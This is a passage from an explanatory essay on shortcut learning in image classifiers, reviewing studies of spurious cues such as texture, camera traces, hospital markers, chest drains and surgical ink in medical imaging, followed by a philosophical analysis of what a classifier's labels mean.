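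Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed images to reduce texture, removed colour, or cut images into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling a three-by-three grid disrupts an object's overall shape, and shuffling a six-by-six grid also disrupts its parts. The figures below are percentages of each group's accuracy on the original images.

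| Cue weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape hurt basic ResNet-50 far more than smoothing did. A better training procedure greatly reduced its dependence on local shape without changing the network's design, as the two ResNet-50 columns show. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, came closest to the human results.

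The comparison between texture and shape isn't quite fair, because the methods did not weaken the two cues equally. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while six-by-six shuffling left about 18% of the shape signal. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the squares. The results are good evidence that ResNet-50 relies heavily on local shape, but weaker evidence that it relies less on texture.

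The two experiments also measure different things. The two-weight wolf classifier described earlier follows snow whenever snow and shape disagree, so a conflict test would show a 100% preference for snow. But if its snow reading were set to zero, it would use shape, and its accuracy would fall only from 95% to 90%. A suppression test would therefore suggest that it depends little on snow. A network can similarly prefer texture in a conflict and still do fairly well without it, so the data in the two texture papers contradict each other less than the titles do.

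The conflict test shows more directly how a classifier will treat a husky on snow. However, its usual score can be misleading because it leaves out answers that match neither cue. A network that matched the shape in 5 of 1,000 images and the texture in another 5 would get the same score as one that matched the shape in 500 and the texture in the other 500.

### Models that combine pictures and text

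CLIP has good results on shape and texture, but scenery still affects it. It was among the 35 networks that Bersch and colleagues tested, and its accuracy also fell as backgrounds became less related to the objects.

A fall in accuracy on unusual backgrounds is not always evidence of a shortcut. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark that sorted animal photographs into easy and hard sets by CLIP's accuracy on them. A model can correctly identify a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water, or mistake a jaguar for a cheetah while relying on the animal itself. Judging by accuracy alone would miss the shortcut in the first case and wrongly infer one in the second.

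In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. They began with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers selected the errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. The researchers then generated pictures with and without each cue. They kept a question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more, which left 124 questions.

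On these questions, all 15 models scored 37.9% or lower, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored 29.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The scores are low partly because the questions were all ones that GPT-4o had got wrong, and other models may make similar mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test, and o3 scored 50.0% on those that contained the misleading cue. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this study, so the scores don't describe the best current systems.

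The study also tested remedies. Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Further training on generated pictures raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues absent from that training. But it also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by about 14 points, evidently because the model had been using some of the same cues to answer them correctly.

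*Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that when vision-language models were asked about an object that had been removed from an image, they often still answered confidently that it was there. The rest of the scene was enough to produce the answer. These edited images are direct examples of conflict images, because the scene suggests an object that is absent.

### Traces of the camera

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that networks also retain information that people may not notice as they would snow, scenery or texture, such as how a photograph was taken and stored. They studied 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A simple linear classifier could often use those numbers to predict the camera's manufacturer or how strongly the image file was compressed.

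A picture's subject could reveal information about the camera, since people may photograph birds with particular lenses, so the researchers masked 95% of each picture when they tested for camera information. Guessing among nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time, but the classifier exceeded 20% accuracy for every vision-language encoder and 30% for some.

These traces can interfere with recognition. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used the encoders to take a query photograph from one camera and find the matching photograph from the other. Some encoders found the match almost every time when the wrong photographs also came from the other type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when the wrong photographs came from the same type as the query.

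In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues traced this sensitivity to correlations in the training data. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, photographs of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test whether such correlations matter, they gave each ImageNet class its own compression setting, applied it to a varying share of that class's images, and trained networks on the results.

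As the correlation between class and compression grew stronger, the networks' features carried more information about compression. They also carried more about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. Accuracy rose on test images with the same correlation but fell on the original test images, which is the pattern that defines a shortcut. When the correlation was at full strength, the network's features separated images by their compression and almost completely mixed the two classes that the researchers plotted.

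The correlations in ordinary datasets are much weaker, and an ordinarily trained network still separated the same two classes well. Blurring images, recolouring them and removing their colour during training also reduced the sensitivity. But a cue like compression is especially easy to miss, because two photographs that differ only in their compression can look identical, whereas someone who inspects a misclassified wolf may notice the missing snow.

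### Vehicles on the road

In the invented pedestrian example, a car failed to brake for someone away from a crossing because its classifier had learned to detect crossings. In a real crash that looks similar, an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a pedestrian crossing.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her changed between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each change the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. The board also found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk. It named the safety driver's failure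 to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

The assumption about crossings was part of the design and did not come from a correlation in training data. Engineers can find such an assumption by reading the specification and remove it by changing the software. A learned shortcut, by contrast, is spread over a network's weights and can arise without anyone intending it or knowing about it. The changing labels may also have involved learned errors, but the board's finding about crossings is not evidence of a shortcut.

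A car could miss a pedestrian in an unusual place because of darkness, a faulty sensor, too few training examples of people with bicycles, or an error in the software that predicts movement. To call the failure a shortcut, investigators would need evidence that a particular cue predicted the label in the training data and that the deployed classifier depended on it.

The most direct test would be to run the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software and change only the suspected cue. If adding a painted crossing made the system recognise the pedestrian, and removing crossings from similar scenes made it miss other people, that would be strong evidence that it relied on crossings. Investigators would have to repeat the test on many scenes, because an edit can introduce artefacts and a single changed output could be a fluke. They would need access to the classifier and its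 training data as well as a record of what the car did.

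## Hospital marks, scanners and treatments in medical images

Shortcuts are easier to study in medical images than in car crashes, where it is hard to show that the software relied on a particular cue. Hospital records often show where an image came from, which machine produced it and what treatment the patient had already received, so researchers can check whether these details predict the diagnosis in the training data and whether a classifier depends on them. Most of the classifiers in these studies are research models that nobody sells or uses on patients. Evidence about products on the market is scarcer and more mixed.

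### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and the Indiana University network 3,807. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

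Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff bring to patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The labelling also differed. Mount Sinai's labels came from software that processed the radiologists' reports and counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

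The researchers trained a model on combined images from Mount Sinai and NIH, then tested it on new images. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test images | AUC of the pooled model |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
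| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model had a higher AUC on the two hospitals together than on either one because AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and combining the hospitals adds pairs whose images come from different places. The test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. If pneumonia was as common in these images as in the full collections, about 73% of the pairs consisted of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. About 2% were the reverse, and the remaining 25% had both images from the same hospital.

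A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets the 73% of pairs right and the 2% wrong. It ties on the remaining 25%, and AUC counts a tie as half, so the rule's AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on the real test images and got 0.861.

The same arithmetic helps explain the model's 0.931. Its scores within each hospital imply that it ranked about 98% of the mixed pairs correctly, roughly the same as the hospital rule. A model that ranks only 73% to 81% of pairs correctly within a hospital is unlikely to do this from the lungs alone. The model's advantage over the hospital rule came almost entirely from pairs within one hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

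The Indiana AUC of 0.815 is therefore better than it looks. Its images all came from one hospital system, so the difference between Mount Sinai and NIH could not raise the score. It is still slightly higher than the model's AUC within either training hospital. The pooled test had overstated how well the model detected pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, though, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

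### Changing only the disease rates

The three hospitals differed in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set, 5% of the men and 5% of the women had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. They trained a model on each set and tested it on new images from the same two hospitals and on the Indiana images.

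| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of the disease, the model did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the difference between the rates grew, its AUC rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. This happened whichever hospital had more of the disease, so a peculiarity of Mount Sinai's patients cannot explain it.

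The gap between internal and external performance was statistically significant for all four unequal sets. The fall in Indiana, from 0.732 to 0.641, is less certain because Indiana had few cases and the two confidence intervals overlap. Still, the overall pattern is what one would expect if the models used the hospital as a cue, much as the wolf classifier used snow.

### How a network can recognise a hospital

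Radiology technicians place a small metal token at the edge of the field of view to distinguish the patient's left and right sides, and hospitals use different tokens. Zech and colleagues found that these tokens strongly influenced a network they had trained to identify the hospital. That network correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. People often describe the study as being about a network that learned to recognize a metal marker.

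The token was one of many signs of which hospital an image came from. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and checked which regions were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. On average, 35.7 regions per image were enough, and no image had fewer than 21. The count may overstate how widely the signs were spread, because each region in the last layers of such a network also receives information from the surrounding parts of the image. Even so, covering the token would probably not have hidden the hospital, because differences in scanning procedure, image processing or file compression could also reveal it.

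The network that identified the hospitals was separate from the ones that detected pneumonia. Its accuracy shows that the images contain information about their origin. The evidence that the pneumonia models used this information comes from the test with different disease rates, but that test does not show which signs of origin they used.

Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable radiographs from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later inspected the images by hand and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed.

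Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, tried to separate the effect of the hospital from that of the scanner. They trained a research classifier to detect COVID-19 on 300 radiographs, all from one hospital and one model of Fujifilm scanner. At a second hospital, its AUC was lower than at the first by 0.098 on images from the same Fujifilm model, by 0.189 on images from a Carestream scanner, and by 0.335 on images from a General Electric scanner, where it did no better than guessing. The General Electric scanner differed from the others in its response function, the relation between the X-rays that reach the detector and the signal it records.

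These failures are not evidence of a shortcut. All of the training images came from the same model of scanner, and half of them showed COVID-19, so the scanner model could not have predicted the label. The network did badly on images unlike those it had learned from. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital can therefore come from unfamiliar images or from a spurious correlation, as in the controlled pneumonia test.

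*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) supports this distinction for another kind of imaging, in which scanners send light into tissue and record the resulting sound waves. Networks could still tell the devices apart after the researchers corrected the images for known differences. But the remaining traces of the device became a harmful shortcut only when the training data linked the device to the disease.

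### COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups built training sets by taking all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, which made the link between source and disease perfect. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what classifiers learn from such data. Research groups usually publish directions for building a model rather than the trained model, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The team therefore trained its own versions, eventually hundreds of them, all research models.

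The first dataset imitated the ones in the published work. Its 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, and its 112,120 negative images from the NIH collection. Arrows that authors had drawn on their figures, for example, appeared only in the positive source. For the second dataset, the researchers used two collections from the same region of Spain, which they expected to be more alike. But the negative images still came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period.

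Models trained on either dataset were almost perfect on new images from that dataset and much worse on images from the other. AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for models trained on one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.70 for models trained on the other. Since random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the fall in performance. Smaller models did no better on outside data. The figures in scientific papers might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish images, some of which came from patients who had tested positive but had normal-looking lungs. They therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the fall remained.

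Attribution maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the arrows and the edges of the picture. To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image it fell from 99.995% to about 99%, so other features were enough to keep that image in the positive class.

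As a control, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more, so the marker's effect did not come just from pasting something into the picture. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the score more than almost all the random patches did.

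Some of these cues could still help a model in external validation, which means testing it on data from places that supplied none of its training data. Patients' position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so a model that relied on position could keep some of its accuracy when trained on one and tested on the other. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays through the chest in images from hospitals they had not been trained on. If either is also linked to COVID-19 at a new hospital, a model can benefit from it there. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. This is a reasonable inference from their experiments, which didn't measure the share directly.

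In Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. The pneumonia experiments suggest that this is not enough, since Mount Sinai and NIH each supplied both kinds. Disease rates also need to be similar across hospitals, or the training has to correct for the difference.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A classifier can also use signs of treatment as a cue. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air between the lung and the chest wall. The tube is easy to see on a radiograph.

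Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a research model that Zech had trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which test images showed a drain, and 80% of those with a pneumothorax did.

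The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and are usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The model therefore performed poorly on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, which the overall AUC did not show.

This comparison is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the marker swap, because nobody changed the drain while keeping the lung the same. Cases with and without drains may differ in other ways, and some groups of patients are harder to diagnose. In the same paper, a network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, a gap to be expected even without a shortcut. A stronger test would use conflict images, such as a chest in which the lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in place. If the model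 labelled these "pneumothorax", the subtlety of the disease could hardly explain the error.

A classifier that relies on chest drains could pass external validation more easily than one that relies on a hospital's token, because many hospitals treat a collapsed lung with a drain. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that such a classifier might work well at new hospitals and still fail in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung do not yet have a drain.

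One remedy is to show the network where the disease is. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (2021) describes a prototype trained on both whole-image labels and outlines of the collapsed lung's edge. Adding the outlines significantly reduced the bias from chest drains, which was strong in an established algorithm trained on public data.

### A marketed product without the drain problem

The drain result does not hold for every product. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a commercial program that detects 124 findings on chest radiographs. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 across 2,557 examinations. The researchers had decided in advance that a drop of more than 0.05 would matter to patients, and they ruled out a drop that large among patients without drains.

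Seah and colleagues also tested the program on tension pneumothorax, a dangerous form in which the trapped air pushes the organs in the middle of the chest to one side. The AUC was 0.997, and the program did slightly better on patients without drains. Only 49 examinations showed the condition, so they put little weight on that difference.

The lead researcher worked for the company that makes the program, although Oakden-Rayner was also one of the authors. A larger limitation is that the test images came from the same population as the training images. The study also shows only that the program can detect a pneumothorax when no drain is present. It doesn't show whether a drain without a pneumothorax would cause a false alarm.

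Seah and colleagues attribute the good result to the detailed labels, which recorded drains as a separate finding. They point out that performance fell most for patients who were not upright, the only one of the four groups studied without a label in training. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. Training with separate labels also still rewards the use of drains as a shortcut, because a drain helps to predict the pneumothorax label.

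Training a network on many findings at once could add shortcuts, since diseases often occur together. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces a program that alters real chest radiographs to show how a classifier's outputs change. The results suggest that leading classifiers for multiple diseases may use one finding as a substitute for another. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) studies shortcuts in a research model that learns from both medical images and text.

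Other pneumothorax products vary widely in sensitivity. A British group compared several that carry the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a device meets European requirements, and presented the results at a radiology conference in 2025. The least sensitive program detected 54.3% of cases and the most sensitive 92.5%, according to AuntMinnie's *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy*. These overall figures cannot show whether chest drains contributed to the difference.

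### Skin markings and melanoma

The clearest evidence of an unwanted cue in a marketed device concerns the violet surgical ink that doctors sometimes use to mark suspicious moles, for instance before removing them. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affected a melanoma classifier approved in Europe as a medical device. They used a magnifying skin camera to photograph the same 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink, and also cropped the pictures to remove the ink.

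In the table, sensitivity is the share of melanomas the device flagged, and specificity is the share of harmless moles it did not flag. The false alarm figures are derived from the specificity.

| Images | Sensitivity (23 melanomas) | Specificity (107 harmless moles) | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

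Adding ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Each mole appeared both with and without ink, so differences between patients cannot explain the change, although they might explain the result in the comparison of chest drains. The AUC fell much less than the specificity. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which changes little if ink raises the scores of harmless moles and melanomas alike. In a clinic where only some moles have ink, the ink would probably disrupt the order more.

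The device also did better on the cropped images than on the images without ink, so removing the ink cannot be the only reason cropping helped. Cropping also removes other surroundings and makes the mole fill more of the picture.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the training images of melanomas than in those of harmless moles. This is plausible, because doctors have more reason to mark a mole that worries them. The ink therefore carries information about the doctor's opinion, and a doctor who uses the device for a second opinion may get a result that partly reflects their own first opinion.

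### Recent tests of the same device

Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested the skin-lesion classifier Moleanalyzer Pro at two Australian clinics between 2021 and 2024. Doctors used it on 373 moles they already considered suspicious enough to remove, and laboratories then examined the tissue. The device flagged 63.2% of the 114 melanomas and correctly cleared 53.7% of the other moles. Its AUC was 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at the other, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

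American and European studies of the device had found sensitivities of 81.6% to 97.1%. The Australian result is worrying, but it doesn't show that a shortcut was responsible. Every mole had already looked suspicious to an experienced doctor, which makes the task harder, and three quarters of the melanomas were at the earliest stage. Miller and colleagues suggest that the training images may not have suited Australian patients.

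Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, tested Moleanalyzer Pro on ordinary close-up photographs of 350 skin lesions and on magnified images from skin cameras. The device had been trained only on magnified images. Its AUC was 0.866 on those and 0.780 on the close-ups, and its sensitivity fell from 88.2% to 60.5%. The researchers cropped the close-ups to remove possible sources of error, including skin markings, so they evidently still considered ink a risk six years after the original experiment. They did not test whether the device still responded to it.

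*DermArtifactDB* (2026) labels seven kinds of artefact, including ink, rulers and coloured patches, in public collections of skin images, so developers can more easily check how often each one appears with melanoma. Outsiders cannot check this for Moleanalyzer Pro's training images, because little information about them is public.

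## Disjunction, proxy or error: what each reading predicts

Surgical ink made a melanoma classifier raise false alarms, and snow made the husky classifier output "wolf". These results don't settle what the label means, because a classifier that outputs it in response to ink or snow may also output it in response to the target. Determining the meaning requires testing both kinds of conflict images, those with the cue but not the target and those with the target but not the cue.

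### Five readings of "wolf"

The token "wolf" could mean *wolf* and sometimes be false. It could also mean *snow*, *wolf or snow*, *wolf on snow*, or *light patch low in the image*. The last is a possibility because *Why Should I Trust You?* describes the classifier as responding to snow or a light background at the bottom. The table lists when the token would be true under each reading, with "grass" standing for any background without snow.

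| Reading of "wolf" | Wolf on snow | Wolf on grass | Husky on snow | Husky on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | true | true | false | false |
| Snow | true | false | true | false |
| Wolf or snow | true | true | true | false |
| Wolf on snow | true | false | false | false |
| Light patch low in the image | usually true | usually false | usually true | usually false |
| **Actual output** | "wolf" | "husky" | "wolf" | "husky" |

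The "snow" row matches the classifier's output in all four columns. The "wolf or snow" row fails to match for the wolf on grass, where a detector for "wolf or snow" would output "wolf" but this classifier outputs "husky". The best-known example of a shortcut therefore looks like a case of proxy content, not disjunctive content.

Every "wolf" token that the classifier produces is true whether the label means *snow* or *wolf or snow*, so these tokens can't separate the two readings. This argument depends instead on the absence of "wolf" tokens for wolves without snow. A missing token is often poor evidence about meaning, since someone who overlooks a dog in the bushes still means *dog* by "dog". But the classifier processes every photograph and has to choose one of two labels, and it chooses "husky" for wolves in plain view whenever the snow is missing. If "wolf" meant *wolf or snow*, "husky"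 would presumably mean *neither*, and it would be false each time.

In the training images, every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so *wolf*, *snow*, *wolf or snow* and *wolf on snow* were all true of every wolf picture and false of every husky picture. All the evidence for distinguishing these readings therefore comes from the later photographs.

The table also can't rule out the plain reading, *wolf*. If the label means *wolf*, the classifier makes mistakes on both kinds of conflict image, but a label can have a meaning and still be applied wrongly. Anyone who always chose the row that best matched the output would find few errors in any classifier, even a bad one. Defending *wolf* therefore requires a reason to count the mismatches as errors rather than as evidence for another reading.

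### How the cut-off changes the pattern

The row that fits can change even if the weights stay the same. In the earlier example of 200 training images, the two-weight classifier gave "wolf" a probability of 68% for an image with snow and a husky-like shape, and 32% for one with a wolf-like shape and no snow. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the classifier labels only the first image "wolf", so its label follows snow.

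If the developer lowers the cut-off to 25%, the classifier applies the label when either cue is present, which is the disjunctive pattern. Raising it to 75% makes the classifier require both cues, which is the pattern for *wolf on snow*. A hospital might choose a low cut-off because missing a disease is worse than a false alarm. A classifier that had followed one cue would then respond to either.

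It would be odd if changing the cut-off, a single number, after training changed what the network's internal states represent. It would be less odd if the label and the score behind it can differ in content, or if the score has no content as definite as "wolf or snow". Either way, anyone comparing the readings has to keep the cut-off fixed.

### Classifiers that respond to the target and the cue

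The COVID-19 models are harder to place in the table. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative radiograph and measured the change in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of COVID-19. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one.

Those changes alone don't show which reading fits, because the label also depends on the starting scores and the cut-off. If both altered images ended above the cut-off, the model would be acting like a detector for "COVID-19 or marker". If only the positive image did, the marker would not be enough by itself for a positive label. The two changes also differ a lot in size, which suggests that the marker's effect depends on what else is in the image, although these results come from only one pair of images.

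If the positive image kept its label without its marker, the disease might still not be the reason, because the image had other signs of its source, such as the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues did find that networks could learn something about the lungs. They trained a pair of image generators to make negative radiographs resemble positive ones and vice versa. The generators made the lungs more opaque to add signs of COVID-19 and less opaque to remove them, much as a radiologist would expect. But they also changed the markers, the annotations and the edges of the picture.

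The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label. Because the alterations changed the lungs and the other features together, this result leaves open how much the lungs contributed. Finding out whether "COVID-19 or marker" fits better than a reading that leaves out the disease would require changing the lungs alone.

Such a reading could be a list of cues, such as "this marker, or an arrow, or high shoulders". It could also be what all these cues indicate, which is that the image came from the positive collection. The two readings agree on the training images, but they would differ on an image that revealed its source in a new way, such as a printed caption naming the collection. If the caption did not affect the network's output, that would support the list.

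Results from other medical classifiers fill in different parts of the table. The melanoma device behaved more like a disjunction, "melanoma or ink", than the husky classifier did. It flagged nearly all the melanomas without ink, but only about half of the harmless moles with ink. The marketed chest program that found collapsed lungs without drains was evidently not just detecting drains, but without a test on drains where the lung isn't collapsed, "pneumothorax or drain" fits its results as well as "pneumothorax" does.

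### Theories that use only causes and probabilities

A theory of content would replace these judgements about fit with a rule. Roche and Sober studied the simplest sort of rule, which they call a purely probabilistic causal theory. It chooses a token's content using only a list of the things that can cause the token and the probabilities that connect each of them to it. The probabilities have to be objective facts, such as frequencies, rather than anyone's degrees of belief, because the theory is meant to explain how beliefs have content.

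Let B be the occurrence of the token and X a candidate for its content. Roche and Sober consider eight basic theories, two of which are equivalent. The last column below shows the result of applying each rule to a label that, among the 200 images, occurs in all those that contain snow and no others. We ignore the light patch for now.

| B's content is X if and only if | Solves the disjunction problem? | Solves the distality problem? | Readings that satisfy the rule or tie for first place |
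|---|---|---|---|
| X is certain given B | no | no | snow; wolf or snow |
| B is certain given X | yes | no | snow; wolf on snow |
| B and X raise each other's probability (two equivalent theories) | yes | no | all four |
| X is more probable given B than any other candidate | no | yes | snow; wolf or snow |
| B is more probable given X than given any other candidate | yes | no | snow; wolf on snow |
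| B raises X's probability by more than any other candidate's | yes | no | snow |
| X raises B's probability by more than any other candidate does | yes | no | snow; wolf on snow |

A "yes" in this table means only that a theory gives the right answer for at least one set of probabilities, which need not be realistic. In Roche and Sober's sense, a theory solves the disjunction problem if, for at least one such set, it selects X and rejects both Y and "X or Y". It solves the distality problem if, for at least one such set, it selects the intended object and rejects both earlier and later links in the causal chain. A "no" is much more serious, because it means that no probabilities would give the right answer.

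The fourth rule, which selects the most probable candidate, shows why the two problems are hard to solve together. Given a token, "X or Y" is always more probable than X if Y sometimes occurs with the token and without X, so the rule always selects the disjunction. But the rule also favors common things, which can help with distality. In one of Roche and Sober's examples, the intended object is present 25% of the time and the nearer cause only 15% of the time. Given the token, the object has a probability of 0.676 and the nearer cause 0.632, so the rule selects the object.

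Rules that compare a probability with its starting value don't favor a disjunction just because it covers more cases. But they don't favor the more distant object for that reason either, and the nearer cause is more closely connected to the token.

Roche and Sober then combined the theories. There are 120 ways to choose two or more of the seven distinct rules, and each choice gives two hybrids, one that requires X to satisfy all the chosen rules and one that requires it to satisfy at least one. None of the 240 hybrids solves both problems. Those that require all the chosen rules fail because one of the rules excludes X. Those that require at least one fail because one of the rules admits an unwanted content. For example, any hybrid of this second kind that includes the most-probable rule admits "X or Y".

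Replacing the probabilities with a standard correlation coefficient or with mutual information didn't help with distality either. One unusual rule, which squares the two probabilities before subtracting so that X's score is Pr(X | B)² − Pr(X)², did solve both problems. Roche and Sober don't endorse it, because there is no obvious reason to square the probabilities rather than, say, cube them. The rule also fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem in which X and Y must each make the token more likely. They conclude that none of the theories they tested is adequate, but that the whole approach deserves more work.

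### Scoring the readings

The sixth rule in the table is the most useful for the wolf example because it is the only one that selects a single reading. It scores a candidate X by the difference measure, Pr(X | B) − Pr(X), which is how much more often X is present when the token B occurs than in general.

The 200 images comprise 95 wolves on snow, 5 wolves without snow, 5 huskies on snow and 95 huskies without snow. If the label follows snow, it is given to the 100 images that contain snow. Snow is in all of these and in half of all 200 images, so *snow* scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. All 100 also contain a wolf or snow, but so do 105 of the 200, so *wolf or snow* scores 1 − 0.525 = 0.475. Wolves are in 95 of the 100 and in half of the 200, so *wolf* scores 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

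If the label instead occurs whenever there is a wolf *or* snow, it occurs in 105 images, of which 100 contain a wolf and 100 contain snow. *Wolf* and *snow* each score 100/105 − 0.5, or about 0.452, and the disjunction scores highest, at 0.475.

| Candidate | Share of all 200 images | Score if the label follows snow | Score if the label follows either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.500 | **0.500** | 0.452 |
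| Wolf or snow | 0.525 | 0.475 | **0.475** |
| Wolf | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.452 |
| Wolf on snow | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.430 |

The scores agree with the comparison of rows and outputs, and some algebra shows why. The difference measure is equal to

Pr(no token) × [Pr(X | token) − Pr(X | no token)].

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if X is present in every image that gets the label and absent from every image that doesn't. Any candidate on the list that fits the output perfectly therefore always wins, and it makes every use of the label true. On this measure, the classifier that follows snow never misrepresents anything, and its label for the husky image correctly indicated snow.

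Someone who thinks the husky's label was an error will see this as a defect of the measure. The measure allows for error only when no candidate on the list fits perfectly, so whether a classifier can be wrong depends on how complete the list is.

The margins are also small. The gap of 0.025 between *snow* and *wolf or snow* comes entirely from the 5 wolves without snow. The husky experiment's training set had no such images, so the four readings would have equal scores. Because the rule requires a single highest score, it would then give the label no content.

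### Causes that occur together

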